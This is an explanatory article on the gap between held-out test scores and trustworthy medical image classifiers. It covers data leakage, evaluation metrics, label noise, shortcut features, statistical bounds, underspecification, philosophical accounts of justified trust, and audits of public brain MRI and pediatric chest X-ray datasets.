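# Does a high test score justify trusting a medical image classifier?

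## What a test score on medical images measures

A medical image classifier is a computer program that takes an image, such as a chest X-ray, a brain scan or a photograph of the retina, and returns a score for how likely it is that the patient has a certain disease. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with many adjustable numbers that a computer sets using labelled examples. Developers usually judge a classifier by running it on images it did not learn from and counting how often its output agrees with the recorded diagnosis. A hospital considering a classifier wants to know whether it will be right about the next patient, and the test result shows this only under certain conditions.

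### Training, tuning and testing

Kim, Jang and colleagues (2020), in *Inconsistency in the use of the term “validation”*, divide the making of a classifier into training, tuning and testing. In training, the computer feeds the network an image from the training set, compares the network's score with the label, and adjusts the network's numbers slightly to move the score towards the label. It goes through the whole set many times. Training does not determine some settings, such as how large each adjustment should be and when to stop. In tuning, the developers try several settings and keep the version that does best on a second set of images. In testing, they run the finished version on a third set, the test set, and report the result.

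Testing on the training images would be worthless, because a large network can fit almost anything. Grote, Genin and Sullivan point out in *Reliability in Machine Learning* that a deep network trained on pure noise will fit that noise and then fail on new data. Scores on the tuning images are inflated too, though less. If the developers kept the best of twenty versions, its score on those images was partly luck. A test set can therefore be used only once. A team that looks at its test result, changes the classifier and tests again has turned the test set into a tuning set. Readers often cannot tell whether this happened. Half of the cancer-imaging studies covered by *Systematic review of research design and reporting of imaging studies* documented two sets of images or fewer, so their reported results may be tuning results, or even training results.

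The average error on a test set estimates a classifier's expected error if the test cases are independent of the classifier, they are independent draws from one fixed distribution, and there are enough of them (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025, *The Benchmarking Epistemology*). The expected error is the average error over an endless supply of further cases from that same distribution.

### Why patients have to be divided, not images

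One patient often supplies many images. A brain MRI, for example, is a stack of slices, and neighbouring slices look much alike. If developers split the slices at random between the training set and the test set, the same tumour appears in both, so the test cases are no longer independent of the classifier.

Li and Oluwadare (2026), in *Duplicate- and Patient-Overlap Leakage in Brain MRI Tumor Classification*, measured how sharing patients between the training and test sets affects the score. They used a public collection of 3,064 slices from 233 patients, each with one of three kinds of tumour. They trained four networks under two schemes with the same set sizes and the same mix of tumours. One scheme kept all of a patient's slices in the same set, and the other assigned each slice separately. For ResNet50, a widely used network, balanced accuracy (the share of correct answers, averaged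 over the three tumour types) was 0.939 with patients kept apart and 0.982 with patients shared, which means about 70% fewer errors. The collection contained no exact duplicates, so copied images cannot explain the gain. Li and Oluwadare could not establish whether the networks relied on the anatomy or the scanner settings that a patient's slices have in common.

Data leakage inflates test scores by amounts that vary too much to correct for afterwards. *Inflation of test accuracy due to data leakage in deep learning-based classification* (2022) reports that splitting retinal scans by image raised the Matthews correlation (0 is chance, 1 is perfect) by 0.07 on one dataset and 0.43 on another. *Eye-Specific Supervision and Fellow-Eye Leakage Audit for Multi-Disease Binocular Fundus Recognition* (2026) reports that Yağış and colleagues found test accuracy inflated by 29% to 55% when they split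 brain scans of Alzheimer's and Parkinson's patients by slice.

This mistake is not rare. Vangala and colleagues (2026), in *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak*, examined a popular brain-tumour collection with 1,600 test images. They could trace 201 of these to specific patients, and 192 of those 201 had another slice from the same patient in the training set. The simple remedy is to keep all of a patient's images in one set, which Tejani, Klontzas and Gatti (2024) recommend to all authors in *Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)*.

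### One thousand chest X-rays

Suppose a hospital tests a pneumonia classifier on one chest X-ray from each of 1,000 patients, none of whom supplied training images. Of these patients, 100 have pneumonia, so the prevalence (the share of patients with the disease) is 10%. The classifier gives each X-ray a score between 0 and 1 and flags those that score above 0.15, a threshold the hospital chose.

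| | Pneumonia | No pneumonia | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 85 | 90 | 175 |
| Not flagged | 15 | 810 | 825 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the classifier flags, here 85 of 100, or 85%. Specificity is the share of healthy cases (those without pneumonia) that it leaves unflagged, here 810 of 900, or 90%. A doctor looking at a flagged X-ray needs the positive predictive value, the share of flagged cases that have the disease, which is 85 of 175, or about 49%. Healthy patients outnumber sick ones nine to one, so about half the flags are false even though the classifier flags only a tenth of healthy patients. Positive predictive value therefore depends on prevalence, and *Diagnostic accuracy of deep learning in medical imaging*, a systematic review, cautions that it may mean little when researchers have artificially balanced the test set.

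Plain accuracy is a poor summary of this table. The classifier labels 895 in 1,000 X-rays correctly, but a program that never flagged anybody would label 900 correctly.

The four counts in the table also apply to only one threshold. If the hospital lowered it to 0.04, the same classifier might catch 95 of the 100 pneumonias and raise 225 false alarms instead of 90. To compare classifiers without fixing a threshold, researchers use the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This curve plots sensitivity against the share of healthy cases flagged at each threshold. The AUC equals the share of all pairs of one diseased and one healthy case in which the diseased case has the higher score, with ties counting half. The 100 X-rays showing pneumonia and the 900 others form 90,000 such pairs. At an AUC of 0.95, which would fit the table above, the classifier ranks 85,500 of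 them correctly. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

AUC depends only on how the model ranks the images, so halving every score would not change it, but the scores could no longer be read as probabilities. Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies of disease. Among 40 X-rays that a well-calibrated model scores at about 0.3, about 12 should show pneumonia. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) show why this matters in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, using prostate cancer as an example. If doctors suggest a biopsy whenever the risk of a high-grade tumour is at least 10%, a model that overestimates risk will lead to many unnecessary biopsies, however well it ranks the patients. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) recommends assessing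 ranking and calibration separately, then asking whether the model leads to better decisions.

All these figures carry sampling error. With only 100 cases of pneumonia, an observed sensitivity of 85% is compatible with a true sensitivity of about 77% to 91%. Van Calster and colleagues cite a rule of thumb of at least 100 to 200 cases in the smaller group when testing on outside data, and the invented hospital's 100 cases only just meet the lower end of that range.

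### Where the labels come from

The hospital decides which patients the table counts as having pneumonia by using a reference standard, the source of the "true" diagnosis against which it scores the classifier. Tejani and colleagues prefer this term to "ground truth", which suggests a certainty that medical labels often lack. For a tumour, the reference standard may be a biopsy. For an X-ray, it may be an expert panel's verdict, one radiologist's reading, or a label that another program extracted from the text of a radiology report.

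Van Calster and colleagues describe an exercise in which seven expert radiologists labelled the same 100 chest X-rays for pneumonia. All seven agreed on 52. One dissented on 24 and two on 13. On the remaining 11, the experts split four to three, so the answer counted as correct depends on which experts the researchers asked.

So some of the 90 false alarms in the table could be pneumonias that the radiologist missed, and some of the 85 hits could be errors that the radiologist and the classifier share. Such labeling errors can make the score too low or too high. A classifier trained and tested on labels from the same radiologist scores higher when it reproduces that radiologist's habits, including habitual mistakes.

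### Validation and validity

Internal validation is testing a classifier on new cases from the source that supplied its training set, as when a hospital holds back some of its own patients. External validation is testing it on cases from a source that supplied no training data, such as another hospital, though Van Calster and colleagues also count later patients from the original hospital as external. A reader can usually tell from the methods section whether the researchers did either.

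Validity is a property of a study's conclusions. In *Internal and external validity*, Patino and Ferreira (2018) define internal validity as the extent to which the results represent the truth in the population studied and are not due to errors of method. External validity is the extent to which the results hold for other patients. They argue that internal validity comes first, because a result that is wrong for the patients studied cannot be generalized to others. QUADAS-3, a tool on the University of Bristol's website for appraising studies of diagnostic tests, makes a similar distinction. Reviewers judge the risk of bias separately from whether the study applies to their question.

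Validating a classifier correctly does not guarantee that a study's conclusions are valid. Suppose researchers test a pneumonia classifier on patients they held back from their own hospital's data, and conclude that it recognises pneumonia in that hospital's patients. They have done an internal validation correctly, but the study lacks internal validity if their conclusion is false of those patients because the labels are bad or the classifier responds to something other than the disease. External validation is also limited, since a good result at a second hospital only shows how the classifier performed there at that time. Van Calster and colleagues therefore reject the label "externally valid" for any model, and Si, Collins and colleagues (2026) likewise hold in *From bedside to bench* that no tool is ever fully validated.

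Published work mixes these terms up. *Artificial intelligence-driven prediction of COVID-19-related hospitalization and death*, a systematic review, defines its item "Internal/External validation" with the definitions of internal and external validity. In machine learning, "validation" can also mean tuning. Kim and colleagues checked 201 papers on diagnosis from medical images that used the word for some step of development. It meant tuning in 118 papers, testing in 74, and both in 9. A classifier "validated on 500 images" may therefore have only a score on the images its developers used to choose the settings, and no test result.

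### Shortcuts

Even when the data are split correctly into training and test sets, a classifier can respond to something other than the disease. It may rely on a shortcut, a feature that correlates with the diagnosis in the data but is not a sign of the disease. Grote and colleagues give the example of annotations on the margins of medical images.

The hospital might X-ray its sickest patients in bed, with a portable machine that stamps a small P in the corner of the picture. Among the 1,000 test X-rays, the P might appear on 85 of the 100 with pneumonia and on 90 of the 900 without. A classifier that responded only to the P would produce exactly the table above. Its AUC would be lower, at 0.875, because it gives only two different scores and so leaves many pairs tied. If it also responded to other traces of bedside care, such as monitoring wires across the chest, its AUC could be higher.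 At a hospital where X-rays showed neither the P nor wires, it would detect no pneumonia.

Keeping each patient in only one set does not prevent this, because the stamp appears in both. The three conditions that Freiesleben and Zezulka list can all hold at the invented hospital. The test score is then a sound estimate of how the classifier will do on further patients there, as long as the hospital keeps stamping its X-rays the same way. They argue that any larger conclusion needs further assumptions, each supported by its own evidence. What would a reader have to know before treating an AUC of 0.95 as a reason to rely on the classifier?

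## Why a test set with the training set's biases cannot vouch for a classifier

A reader would have to know whether anything other than the disease could have produced the score, as the invented hospital's stamp could have. *Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims* (2026), a study of classifiers for pneumonia in children, warns that a model can do well on medical images without having learned anything a clinician would accept as evidence.

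### The argument in six steps

Let P be the distribution the test set was drawn from, meaning the mix of images and diagnoses its source would keep producing if nothing changed.

1. The researchers draw the test images from P.
2. The score on those images estimates how often the classifier is right on P.
3. In P, some feature that is not a sign of the disease goes closely with the diagnosis.
4. A classifier that responds to this feature can therefore be right on P as often as one that responds to the disease, or more often.
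5. Either classifier would get a high score, so a high score does not show which of them the researchers have.
6. The two classifiers differ in accuracy wherever the feature and the disease come apart. The score therefore gives no assurance about accuracy in such places, and no assurance that the classifier recognises the disease even in P.

Steps 1 and 2 are ordinary statistics. Step 3 is a factual claim about a particular collection of images, so it is the best place to challenge the conclusion. A weak shortcut cannot explain a high score by itself. If a mark appears on 60% of diseased images and 40% of healthy ones, a classifier that responds only to the mark is right 60% of the time, so one that scores 95% must also be using other features. But those features may be shortcuts too, and nobody has a complete list of the features in an X-ray.

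### Hoeffding's bound, and why more images do not help

How good is the estimate in step 2? Wassily Hoeffding proved a theorem in 1963 that answers this for any classifier. Give each test image a 1 if the classifier is right and a 0 if it is wrong. The test score, p̂, is the average of these numbers over n images, and p is the classifier's true accuracy on P. If the images are independent draws from P, then for any margin ε, as *AutoSpec* (2024) states the theorem:

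Pr( |p̂ − p| ≥ ε ) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²)

The left side is the probability that the score differs from the true accuracy by ε or more. For 10,000 images at 95% confidence, we set the right side to 0.05 and get ε² = ln(40) / 20,000, or about 0.000184, so the margin ε is about 0.0136. If the score is 95%, we can therefore say with 95% confidence that the accuracy on P is between roughly 93.6% and 96.4%.

The same formula gives the number of images needed for a chosen margin. *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (2019) gives 185 images for a margin of 10 points at 95% confidence, and 26,492 for a margin of 1 point at 99%. The margin shrinks as 1/√n (*Patterns, predictions, and actions*, 2021), so a margin one tenth as wide takes a hundred times as many images. Hoeffding's margin is conservative because it has to hold for a classifier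 of any accuracy. For a classifier that is right about 95% of the time, the usual approximation gives a margin of about 0.4 points either way on 10,000 images.

Grote and colleagues add that the guarantee applies before anyone draws the sample, so a particular test set may still be unrepresentative by bad luck, though this seldom happens when n is large.

With a million images, Hoeffding's margin falls to 0.14 points, but p is still the accuracy on P. If P contains a shortcut, so do the extra images. The theorem requires only independent draws and numbers between 0 and 1, so it holds whether the classifier responds to a stamp in the corner or a shadow on the lung.

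### A marker on 95% of diseased images

Suppose a test set has 5,000 diseased and 5,000 healthy images, with a small marker on 95% of the diseased images and 5% of the healthy ones. One classifier, the marker-reader, labels an image diseased exactly when the marker is there. Another, the disease-reader, responds only to signs of the disease and is right on 90% of diseased and 90% of healthy images, marked or not. The table gives their accuracy on this test set and on two others of the same size.

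| Where the marker appears | Marker-reader | Disease-reader |
|---|---|---|
| On 95% of diseased and 5% of healthy images | 95% | 90% |
| On half of each | 50% | 90% |
| On 5% of diseased and 95% of healthy images | 5% | 90% |

A developer with only the first test set would choose the marker-reader. Chance is unlikely to explain this mistake, because the 5-point gap is well outside the margins just calculated. The marker-reader is more accurate on P, so collecting more images from P would only make the developer more confident in the wrong choice.

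Training also favors the marker. Suppose a network could detect both the marker and the signs of disease. On the first test set, the two would give different predictions for 1,400 images, and the marker's would be correct for 950 of them. For a network using only these two predictions, the most accurate rule is to follow the marker every time.

*Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) makes a comparison like the one in the three rows. It tests training methods on an original test set, a balanced one in which the shortcut and the diagnosis are uncorrelated, and an inverted one in which 95% of the images pair them in ways that were rare in training. A method that does not rely on the shortcut should perform about the same on all three.

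A theorem also limits how far accuracy can fall at a new site, but a test at the original site measures only one of the limit's three parts. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, splits the bound on the error at the new site this way. The first part is the error at the original site. The second is the discrepancy between the sites, defined as the largest difference, over all pairs of available classifiers, between how often the two disagree at the original site and how often they disagree at the new one. The third is the lowest total error that any single available classifier achieves across both sites.

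Suppose the marker-reader moves from the first row of the table to the second, and these two classifiers are the only ones available. The home test measures only the marker-reader's error at home, which is 5%. The two classifiers disagree on 14% of images at home and 50% in the new place, a discrepancy of 36 points. The disease-reader has the lowest combined error, 10% in each place, for a total of 20%. The bound on the marker-reader's error in the new place is therefore 5 + 36 + 20, or 61%, and its actual error there is 50%.

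A better training method cannot, in general, close the gap without labels from the new place. Suppose two new hospitals have identical images of a kind that the home data never included, and these images mean disease at one hospital but not at the other. A method that learns only from the home data has the same information in both cases, so it cannot guarantee a low error at both hospitals. Nor is it enough for the relation between image and diagnosis to be the same in both places and the discrepancy to be small. Under those conditions, according to a theorem in *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020), a method that learns from labelled home images and unlabelled new ones can still, with high probability, have an error above one half. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes a recent line of work in which the method therefore examines unlabelled images from the new place and either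 returns a classifier with low error or rejects the images.

### Equal scores, different behaviour

The classifier that relied on the marker and the one that relied on signs of disease at least had different scores. If the second had also scored 95%, the first test set could not have distinguished them, and the developers would have kept whichever one training happened to produce.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it could return many different classifiers with about equally good held-out scores. A medically irrelevant detail of training can then determine how the classifier behaves on other data. The researchers trained ten copies of a classifier for diabetic retinopathy (retinal damage caused by diabetes). The copies differed only in the random numbers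 used to start the last stage of training. On the standard test set of 3,712 images, their AUCs were close together. On 287 images from a camera type absent from the training data, the AUCs varied more, and the smaller sample did not easily explain the difference (p = 0.007). Two of the copies had nearly the same calibration on each of the four familiar camera types but clearly different calibration on the fifth.

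D'Amour and colleagues also trained ten copies of a skin classifier, but the evidence from this test is weaker. The copies' accuracy varied more within some skin types than it did overall. For one skin type, with 798 images, the extra variation was larger than chance would usually produce (p = 0.03), but for another, with 437 images, it could be due to chance. The researchers call these results exploratory.

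They found their largest effects outside medicine, when they trained fifty copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. The standard deviation of the copies' accuracy was 0.1 percentage points on ordinary test photographs and 2.4 on heavily pixelated ones. A copy's ranking on the ordinary photographs did little to predict its ranking on the pixelated ones.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from the problem in the marker example. In that example, a classifier must use the shortcut to get the best possible score on P, so a developer who wants one that detects the disease itself has to accept a lower score. Under underspecification, a sound classifier may be among the top scorers, and the developer could choose it without accepting a lower score but has no test to identify it. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) concludes that, without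 further assumptions, validation on data from the same source does not reliably show which model to choose for use on other data.

Test scores from one source do sometimes predict how models will rank on new data. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe how Recht and colleagues rebuilt the ImageNet test set from scratch and ran well-known models on it. The models did about 11% to 14% worse than on the original, but their ranking held. Those models, however, were different designs developed over several years, and some were much better than others, whereas D'Amour and colleagues compared copies of one design with nearly equal scores. A high rank may be a fair reason to prefer one network design to another, but it is much weaker evidence about the one trained copy that a hospital installs.

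### A score that does not transfer, and a score that never measured the skill

The marker-reader's score of 95% is correct but can mislead in two ways. A study lacks external validity if it concludes that the marker-reader will be right about 95% of the time at another hospital, when the marker is unrelated to the disease there. It lacks internal validity if it concludes that the marker-reader recognises the disease in the home hospital's patients.

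A classifier can lose accuracy at a new hospital, or fail to recognise the disease, and either failure can occur without the other. A classifier that recognises the disease at its original hospital might drop to 75% accuracy at one whose scanner makes blurrier images. If a classifier relies on the markers a hospital puts on its images instead, it keeps its 95% accuracy at another hospital that marks images in the same way, even though it still doesn't recognise the disease.

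Signs of the second failure appear in the home data. Of the 5,000 diseased images in the first test set, 250 have no marker. The marker-reader detects none of these, and the disease-reader detects 225. But these 250 images are only 2.5% of the test set, so missing all of them lowers the marker-reader's accuracy by just 2.5 points.

Machine-learning researchers do not all distinguish internal from external problems in the same way. Liao, Taori and colleagues, who reviewed 107 survey papers on evaluation failures in *Are We Learning Yet?* (2021), call a problem internal if it arises within one dataset and its measure of success, such as a test set that is too small or a feature that gives away the label. They call a problem external if it concerns the relation between that dataset and the wider task, and they include dataset bias in this group. The marker could be either kind of problem, because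 it gives away the label if a technician adds it because of the diagnosis, but looks more like dataset bias if it is there because the sick patients came from a different clinic.

Patino and Ferreira's definition, which starts from a study's conclusion, avoids this difficulty. Freiesleben and Zezulka borrow a term for the second failure from psychological testing, "construct irrelevance", which means that something other than the skill being tested affects the result. For example, a mathematics test with long, convoluted questions partly measures reading. Such influences are hard to detect because they can raise or lower a score, depending on the factor.

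### What would justify trust

Philosophers who have written about this largely agree that a good held-out score is not enough to justify trusting a classifier. They disagree about what else is needed, especially about whether it matters in itself what the classifier responds to.

Durán and Jongsma, in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (2021), defend computational reliabilism, the view that a doctor is justified in believing a reliable program's output without needing to see how the program works inside. They add that this justification is necessary but not sufficient for acting on the output, since the doctor still has to deliberate about what is desirable for the patient.

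In *Beyond transparency*, Durán sorts the evidence for reliability into three kinds: technical performance, the use of established science in designing the program, and acceptance by the relevant communities after testing and debate. One of Durán's examples shows why technical performance is not enough. In 2016 Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a network on more than 1,850 identity photographs to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces, and reported an AUC of 0.954. When they retrained it with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which they took as evidence that the original result was not due to overfitting. Durán replies that no score could justify calling someone a criminal on the basis of facial traits, because criminality depends on laws and social circumstances, and the program is not based on what is known about either.

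Retraining on random labels would not have revealed a shortcut. Random labels are unrelated to anything in the photograph, including any marker, so a classifier that relied on a marker would also have scored at chance.

Grote and colleagues doubt that computational reliabilism can justify trust in classifiers as fully as its defenders want. Two of its safeguards, a history of successful use and the trust of experts, presuppose settled standards for using such programs, but classifiers are unsettling those standards in medicine. The theory may therefore assume what it was supposed to provide. Shortcuts make this problem worse, because radiologists' approval gives little reason to trust a classifier if none of them could have noticed the marker.

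Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, argues that trusting a classifier requires more than reliability. Users should trust it only if they are in a position to know that its outputs are correct, and knowledge requires safety, meaning that the belief could not easily have been false. Someone who looks at a clock stopped at 8:14 when it happens to be 8:14 forms a true belief, but would have formed a false one by looking a minute later. Vandenburgh compares this to a Covid classifier whose negative X-rays came from one collection and whose positive ones came from another. The classifier relied partly on the space above patients' shoulders, so a healthy patient in a slightly different position might have got the same result as a sick one.

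This condition explains what is wrong with the marker-reader even at a hospital where it is usually right. It also allows a program to use irrelevant information when doing so is harmless. Vandenburgh describes a toy program that uses an irrelevant quantity in its calculation but gives the right answer whatever that quantity is, and counts its outputs as safe.

It is hard to say which alternatives count as close. At one point Vandenburgh suggests that they include any possibility whose probability, given the classifier's output, is above some threshold. On the first test set, 5% of the images that the marker-reader flags are healthy, against 10% for the disease-reader, so by that measure the marker-reader is safer. To get the intended verdict, one has to count hypothetical cases, such as the same healthy patient with a marker added, however rarely they occur. Vandenburgh counts such cases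 when discussing shortcuts but does not fully reconcile the two ideas, so a hospital applying the condition would have to choose between them.

Grote and colleagues require a robust classifier's performance to stay fairly stable under the changes one can reasonably expect. How much loss is tolerable depends on how serious the errors are. They offer no single test of trustworthiness, and showing robustness takes trial and error, knowledge of the field and outside data. They also point out that causal knowledge is often incomplete, so outside textbook cases it can be hard to tell whether a statistical relationship is spurious or meaningful.

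Freiesleben and Zezulka turn their demand for further assumptions into a procedure. The researcher states the intended conclusion, lists the assumptions it needs, gathers evidence for and against each, and narrows the conclusion to what the evidence supports. They apply this to image recognition and to predictions about people's lives. The procedure gives the following for the marker-reader and its 95%.

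| Conclusion | What it needs besides the score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| It will be right on about 95% of further cases from P | Enough independent test cases from P | Supported |
| It will be right about 95% of the time elsewhere | Stable accuracy across the places in question | False where the marker is unrelated to the disease |
| It recognises the disease | A test that captures the task and not something else | False |
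| Doctors should act on its flags | Benefits that outweigh harms, fairness between groups, no bad side effects | Open |

This is the most practical of the four positions for someone reading a study, because they can apply it without first settling what knowledge or trust is. A reliabilist and a follower of Vandenburgh could fill in the same table and disagree only about how much the third row matters when the first is secure.

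### Does every induction face this problem?

One objection is that if a possible difference between tested and future cases were enough to rule out trust in a classifier, it would also rule out trust in nearly all of medicine. A drug trial covers only the patients who took part in it, and a radiologist trains at a handful of hospitals. Future patients may differ from those in the trial or at those hospitals.

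This objection does not apply to part of the argument, because the marker-reader fails to recognise the disease even in the patients the researchers tested. The rest of the argument does concern future cases, but it differs from the general problem of induction, in which no further observation could settle the doubt. The original test cannot distinguish the two classifiers, but a test set in which the marker is unrelated to the disease can, because the marker-reader scores 50% on it and the other classifier scores 90%.

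Vandenburgh holds that a classifier needs to withstand only the shifts one expects to meet in use, and notes that people are no better protected against unlikely tricks. A driver in ordinary countryside can know that a roadside building is a barn, even though a film crew could have put up a painted front. The driver could not know this in a district full of painted fronts. A critic must therefore give some reason to think that a shortcut is likely. Critics of medical image classifiers have plenty of reason to think so. *Counterfactual Analysis of Extent Leakage from Annotation-Derived Prompts* (2026) calls shortcuts well documented in the field and cites several studies, including one of pneumonia classifiers at three hospital systems.

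The objection still has some force, because each new test deals only with the shortcuts that somebody thought of. Better tests can make trust more reasonable, but they can't guarantee that it is justified. *Predicting is not Understanding* warns that even a high score on data from elsewhere may be an accident, and that such a model could still fail unexpectedly.

### What if the shortcut also holds where the classifier is used?

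A hospital manager might raise a more practical objection. If the marker appears on 95% of diseased and 5% of healthy images at this hospital, and will continue to, then the marker-reader will be right 95% of the time there, more often than the disease-reader. The manager may therefore see no reason for the hospital to care how the classifier reaches its answers.

*Counterfactual Analysis of Extent Leakage from Annotation-Derived Prompts* follows Geirhos and colleagues in defining shortcuts as rules that work on standard benchmarks and fail in real-world conditions. By that definition, a feature that held up in practice would not be a shortcut, but this changes only what the feature is called. The manager's arithmetic is right, and the objection succeeds on the narrow question of how many patients the classifier will label correctly, as long as its assumption holds.

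The biases in a test set are often absent when the classifier is used, because they result from diagnoses it is supposed to help doctors make. D'Amour and colleagues discuss a skin-cancer classifier that relied heavily on surgical ink, which doctors had drawn around lesions they already judged to be cancerous. In practice, the classifier would be used before doctors make that judgement, so the ink would not yet be there. If it were, the classifier's output would only repeat what the doctor had just decided. The same is true of any trace of treatment, such as a chest drain in a patient with a collapsed lung.

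Overall accuracy also doesn't show which patients a classifier helps. The classifier that detects the marker misses every diseased patient without one. If staff add the marker when they suspect the disease, these are the patients nobody suspected, who would have benefited most from a second opinion. A hospital might reasonably prefer the classifier that detects the disease itself with 90% accuracy, because it finds nine in ten of these patients.

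The link between the marker and the disease may also change over time. A hospital can buy new machines or change its routines, and staff who learn what a classifier responds to may start to work differently. The test score is no evidence that the link will last, because the score would have been 95% whether or not the hospital was about to change its labels the following week.

A classifier may have good reason to use information other than signs of the disease itself. Doctors, for example, use a patient's age and smoking habits to judge how likely lung cancer is. A feature of the image could be useful in the same way if it is present before anyone suspects the disease, stays linked to the disease over time, and adds information the doctor does not already have. Whether it meets these conditions depends on how it got into the images, and a test score does not measure that.

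## Checking how the test set was put together

To learn how a feature got into the images, a reader has to look at how people collected them, and much of this doesn't require running the classifier. The methods section should include where the diseased and healthy images came from, how the researchers divided them, and who or what labeled them. If the data are public, anyone can also inspect the files, as several researchers did in 2026 for two heavily used collections, one of brain MRI slices and one of children's chest X-rays.

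### Where each class came from

If the sick patients' images come from one archive and the healthy patients' from another, anything that distinguishes the archives also predicts the diagnosis. Neural networks are good at finding such differences. In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, Rafferty and Rajan (2025) trained a network to predict which of four public collections a chest X-ray came from, and it was almost always right.

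In a popular brain-tumour collection on Kaggle, a data-sharing website, most of the tumour images come from a different archive than the tumour-free ones. Its curator merged three older collections, figshare, SARTAJ and Br35H. Asare (2026), in *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models*, traced the images to their sources and matched 391 of the 400 tumour-free test images to Br35H and none to figshare. Duong, Maswita and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Quantum Layer Help?*, traced 4,846 of the 5,400 tumour images to figshare. They matched most of the tumour-free images to SARTAJ, so SARTAJ and Br35H may share images.

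The image files differ by source archive. Figshare's slices measure 512 by 512 pixels, and 99% of the tumour-free images have some other size. *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* tested how well such differences predict the label by training a file-only predictor, which receives a file's dimensions, size in bytes, colour mode and compression settings but not the picture. This predictor separated tumour from no tumour with a balanced accuracy of 0.959. Two networks trained on the pictures, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, reached 0.965 and 0.967, and the best of nine networks reached 0.989.

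The networks never received the file properties, because the researchers had resized all the pictures to one grid. But resizing leaves slight blurring that depends on the original size, and archives also differ in brightness and framing. The 0.959 therefore measures how closely source and diagnosis are associated, but it doesn't establish what the networks used. A network that scores 0.989 could be detecting tumours, differences between archives, or both.

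Duong and colleagues tested this by painting over each figshare tumour with the median brightness of the rest of the head. Depending on the classifier, between 0.2% and 2.1% of the original images were labelled "no tumour", compared with 0.2% to 2.2% of the painted ones. The painted patch kept the tumour's outline, so the classifiers might have responded to that. Still, a classifier that relied on the appearance of tumour tissue should have changed its answer more often.

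### Nine models and one collection of children's X-rays

*Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims* reports on nine networks trained on an image collection released by Kermany and colleagues. Eight of the networks had been pretrained on other images. The collection has 5,216 images for training, 16 for tuning and 624 for testing, each labelled normal or pneumonia. The paper also examines whether the official test set resembled the training pool.

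A partition classifier can test whether images were divided into sets at random. The researchers label each image with the set it came from and train a classifier to predict that label. If the images had been divided at random, the classifier would do no better than chance on images it wasn't trained on, with an AUC near 0.5. Here the researchers used a pretrained ResNet-50 to turn each image into a list of numbers, then fitted a simple statistical model to those numbers.

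| Sets the classifier had to tell apart | AUC |
|---|---|
| Training pool and official test set, all images | 0.697 |
| The same, pneumonia images only | 0.664 |
| The same, normal images only | 0.898 |
| The same, all images, with the set labels shuffled | 0.503 |
| The researchers' own training and tuning sets | 0.542 |

The last two rows are controls, and both are close to chance. The difference is therefore between the official sets, mostly in the X-rays of healthy children. The researchers also convert the classifier's balanced error rate, ε, into a distance, 2(1 − 2ε), which is 0 for indistinguishable sets and 2 for perfectly separable ones. For normal images the distance was 1.226, or an error rate of about 19%. The information released with the collection does not explain the difference.

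More worryingly, the file-only predictor had a balanced accuracy of 0.992 when the researchers repeatedly fitted it on four fifths of the training pool and tested it on the remaining fifth. Its balanced accuracy fell to 0.496, no better than chance, when they fitted it on the whole pool and ran it on the official test set. Somebody must have stored or processed the normal and pneumonia pictures differently in the training pool, in a way that did not carry over to the test set.

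The study's results are consistent with the networks having used these traces, but do not show that they did. The eight pretrained networks flagged at least 96% of the official test set's pneumonias, but also flagged between 33% and 44% of its healthy children. Something about those healthy children's X-rays differed from what the networks had learned to classify as normal.

### Why re-splitting hides the shortcut

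Some researchers who use the Kermany X-rays pool all the images and divide them again at random. About 89% of the images in the new test set come from the old training pool, where file properties alone predict the diagnosis almost perfectly. A file-only predictor that kept its 0.992 on those images and guessed on the rest would score about 0.94. It could score higher, because its new training set would include images from the old test set.

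The partition classifier would no longer detect a problem either, since both new sets would be random samples of the same pooled images. The test score would be a sound estimate of accuracy on those images, but they would still contain the shortcut. The official split revealed the shortcut only because its test set, for whatever reason, did not reproduce the pattern.

Published scores on this collection depend on how the test set was put together. *Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims* cites 93.7% accuracy from Stephen and colleagues, who re-split the images, and 98.8% from Kundu and colleagues, who pooled the images and split them repeatedly. Of the paper's own networks, the one with the highest AUC reached 85.8% on the official test set. The three teams also used different networks and training methods, so the gaps do not measure the effect of the shortcut. The scores cannot be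 used to rank the networks either, because the test sets differed.

An official split does not always help. The predictor scored 0.959 on the brain-tumour collection's official test set because the same archives had supplied both the training and test sets. A partition classifier score near 0.5 is therefore only modest reassurance, since it suggests that the two sets are alike, and they may contain the same shortcuts.

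### Slices of the same eye

Random division also inflates scores when it puts slices of one patient's scan in both the training and test sets, as in the brain MRI studies described earlier. The same happens with optical coherence tomography, which builds a three-dimensional scan of the retina from a stack of slices. In *Inflation of test accuracy due to data leakage*, Tampu, Eklund and Haj-Hosseini (2022) trained the same small network fifty times with slices assigned to the sets individually, and fifty times with each scan or patient kept within one set.

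Tampu and colleagues tested a network on 3,231 slices from 45 people, with three possible diagnoses. Mean accuracy was 89.9% when they divided the data into training and test sets slice by slice, and 60.3% when they kept all the slices from a scan in the same set. On a much larger collection of eye scans, released by Kermany and colleagues, the figures were 77.0% and 66.9%. On the official split of that larger collection, the network scored 91.1%. Tampu and colleagues compared the patient numbers in the file names and found that 92% of the official test images belonged to patients who were also in the training set. A later release had no such overlap, and the network scored 70.4% on its official split.

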